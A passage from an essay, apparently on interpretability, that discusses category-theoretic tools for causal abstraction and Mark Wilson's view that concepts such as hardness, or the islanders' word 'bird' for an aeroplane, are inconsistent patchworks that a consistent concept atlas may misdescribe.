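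Wang hopes later work will make the heavier tools necessary, especially *cohomology*, which turns failures of gluing into computable algebraic quantities. But for a simplified version of the four-state counterexample, Wang expects $H^1$, the quantity that usually signals an obstruction, to be zero even though gluing fails. The obstruction would then have to show up elsewhere in the calculation.

Category theory also helps organise competing definitions of causal abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many of them are special cases of a *natural transformation*, a family of translations that give the same result whether one translates before or after an operation. Interventional consistency has the same form. This makes the definitions easier to compare, but it doesn't help check whether a particular map describes a particular network correctly.

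### Concepts that are already a patchwork

All these tests treat inconsistency as a fault in the maps. If human concepts are themselves inconsistent, a perfectly consistent atlas may misdescribe them.

The philosopher Mark Wilson argues in *Wandering Significance* (2006) that many concepts are patchworks of this kind. One of his examples is hardness, which people test in some materials by scratching them and in others by pressing a point into them. These tests don't measure the same quantity. In an earlier paper, *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), Wilson imagines islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. They call it a bird if they first see it flying, but a house if they first find it on the ground in the jungle with its crew camped around it. Either way, they believe they are using the word as they always have.

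One reply is that atlases are meant to handle patchworks. An atlas can include several standards of hardness, as long as the translations between them are consistent where two standards apply to the same material. If scratching and pressing rank some materials differently, we can split the concept into scratch hardness and indentation hardness, as engineers already do.

Another reply is that some inconsistencies are mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that we can describe a system as misrepresenting something only if we sometimes prefer a simpler account to one that fits its behaviour exactly. The same seems true of people. A doctor who declares a sedated patient dead because the EEG is flat has made an error and hasn't revealed a new patch of the concept "dead". If an atlas reproduced every use of the word, we couldn't use it to identify any of them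 as wrong.

These replies work for hardness and for the doctor, but not for the islanders. Before they encounter an aeroplane, nothing in their use of "bird" determines whether the word applies to one. A consistent atlas could classify the aeroplane as a bird or as not a bird, and no test on the islanders' earlier usage would favour either choice. If the atlas includes either classification, an AI that relies on it will be certain about a question the islanders have never considered. Leaving the aeroplane outside every region would be more accurate, even though the atlas would then be incomplete.
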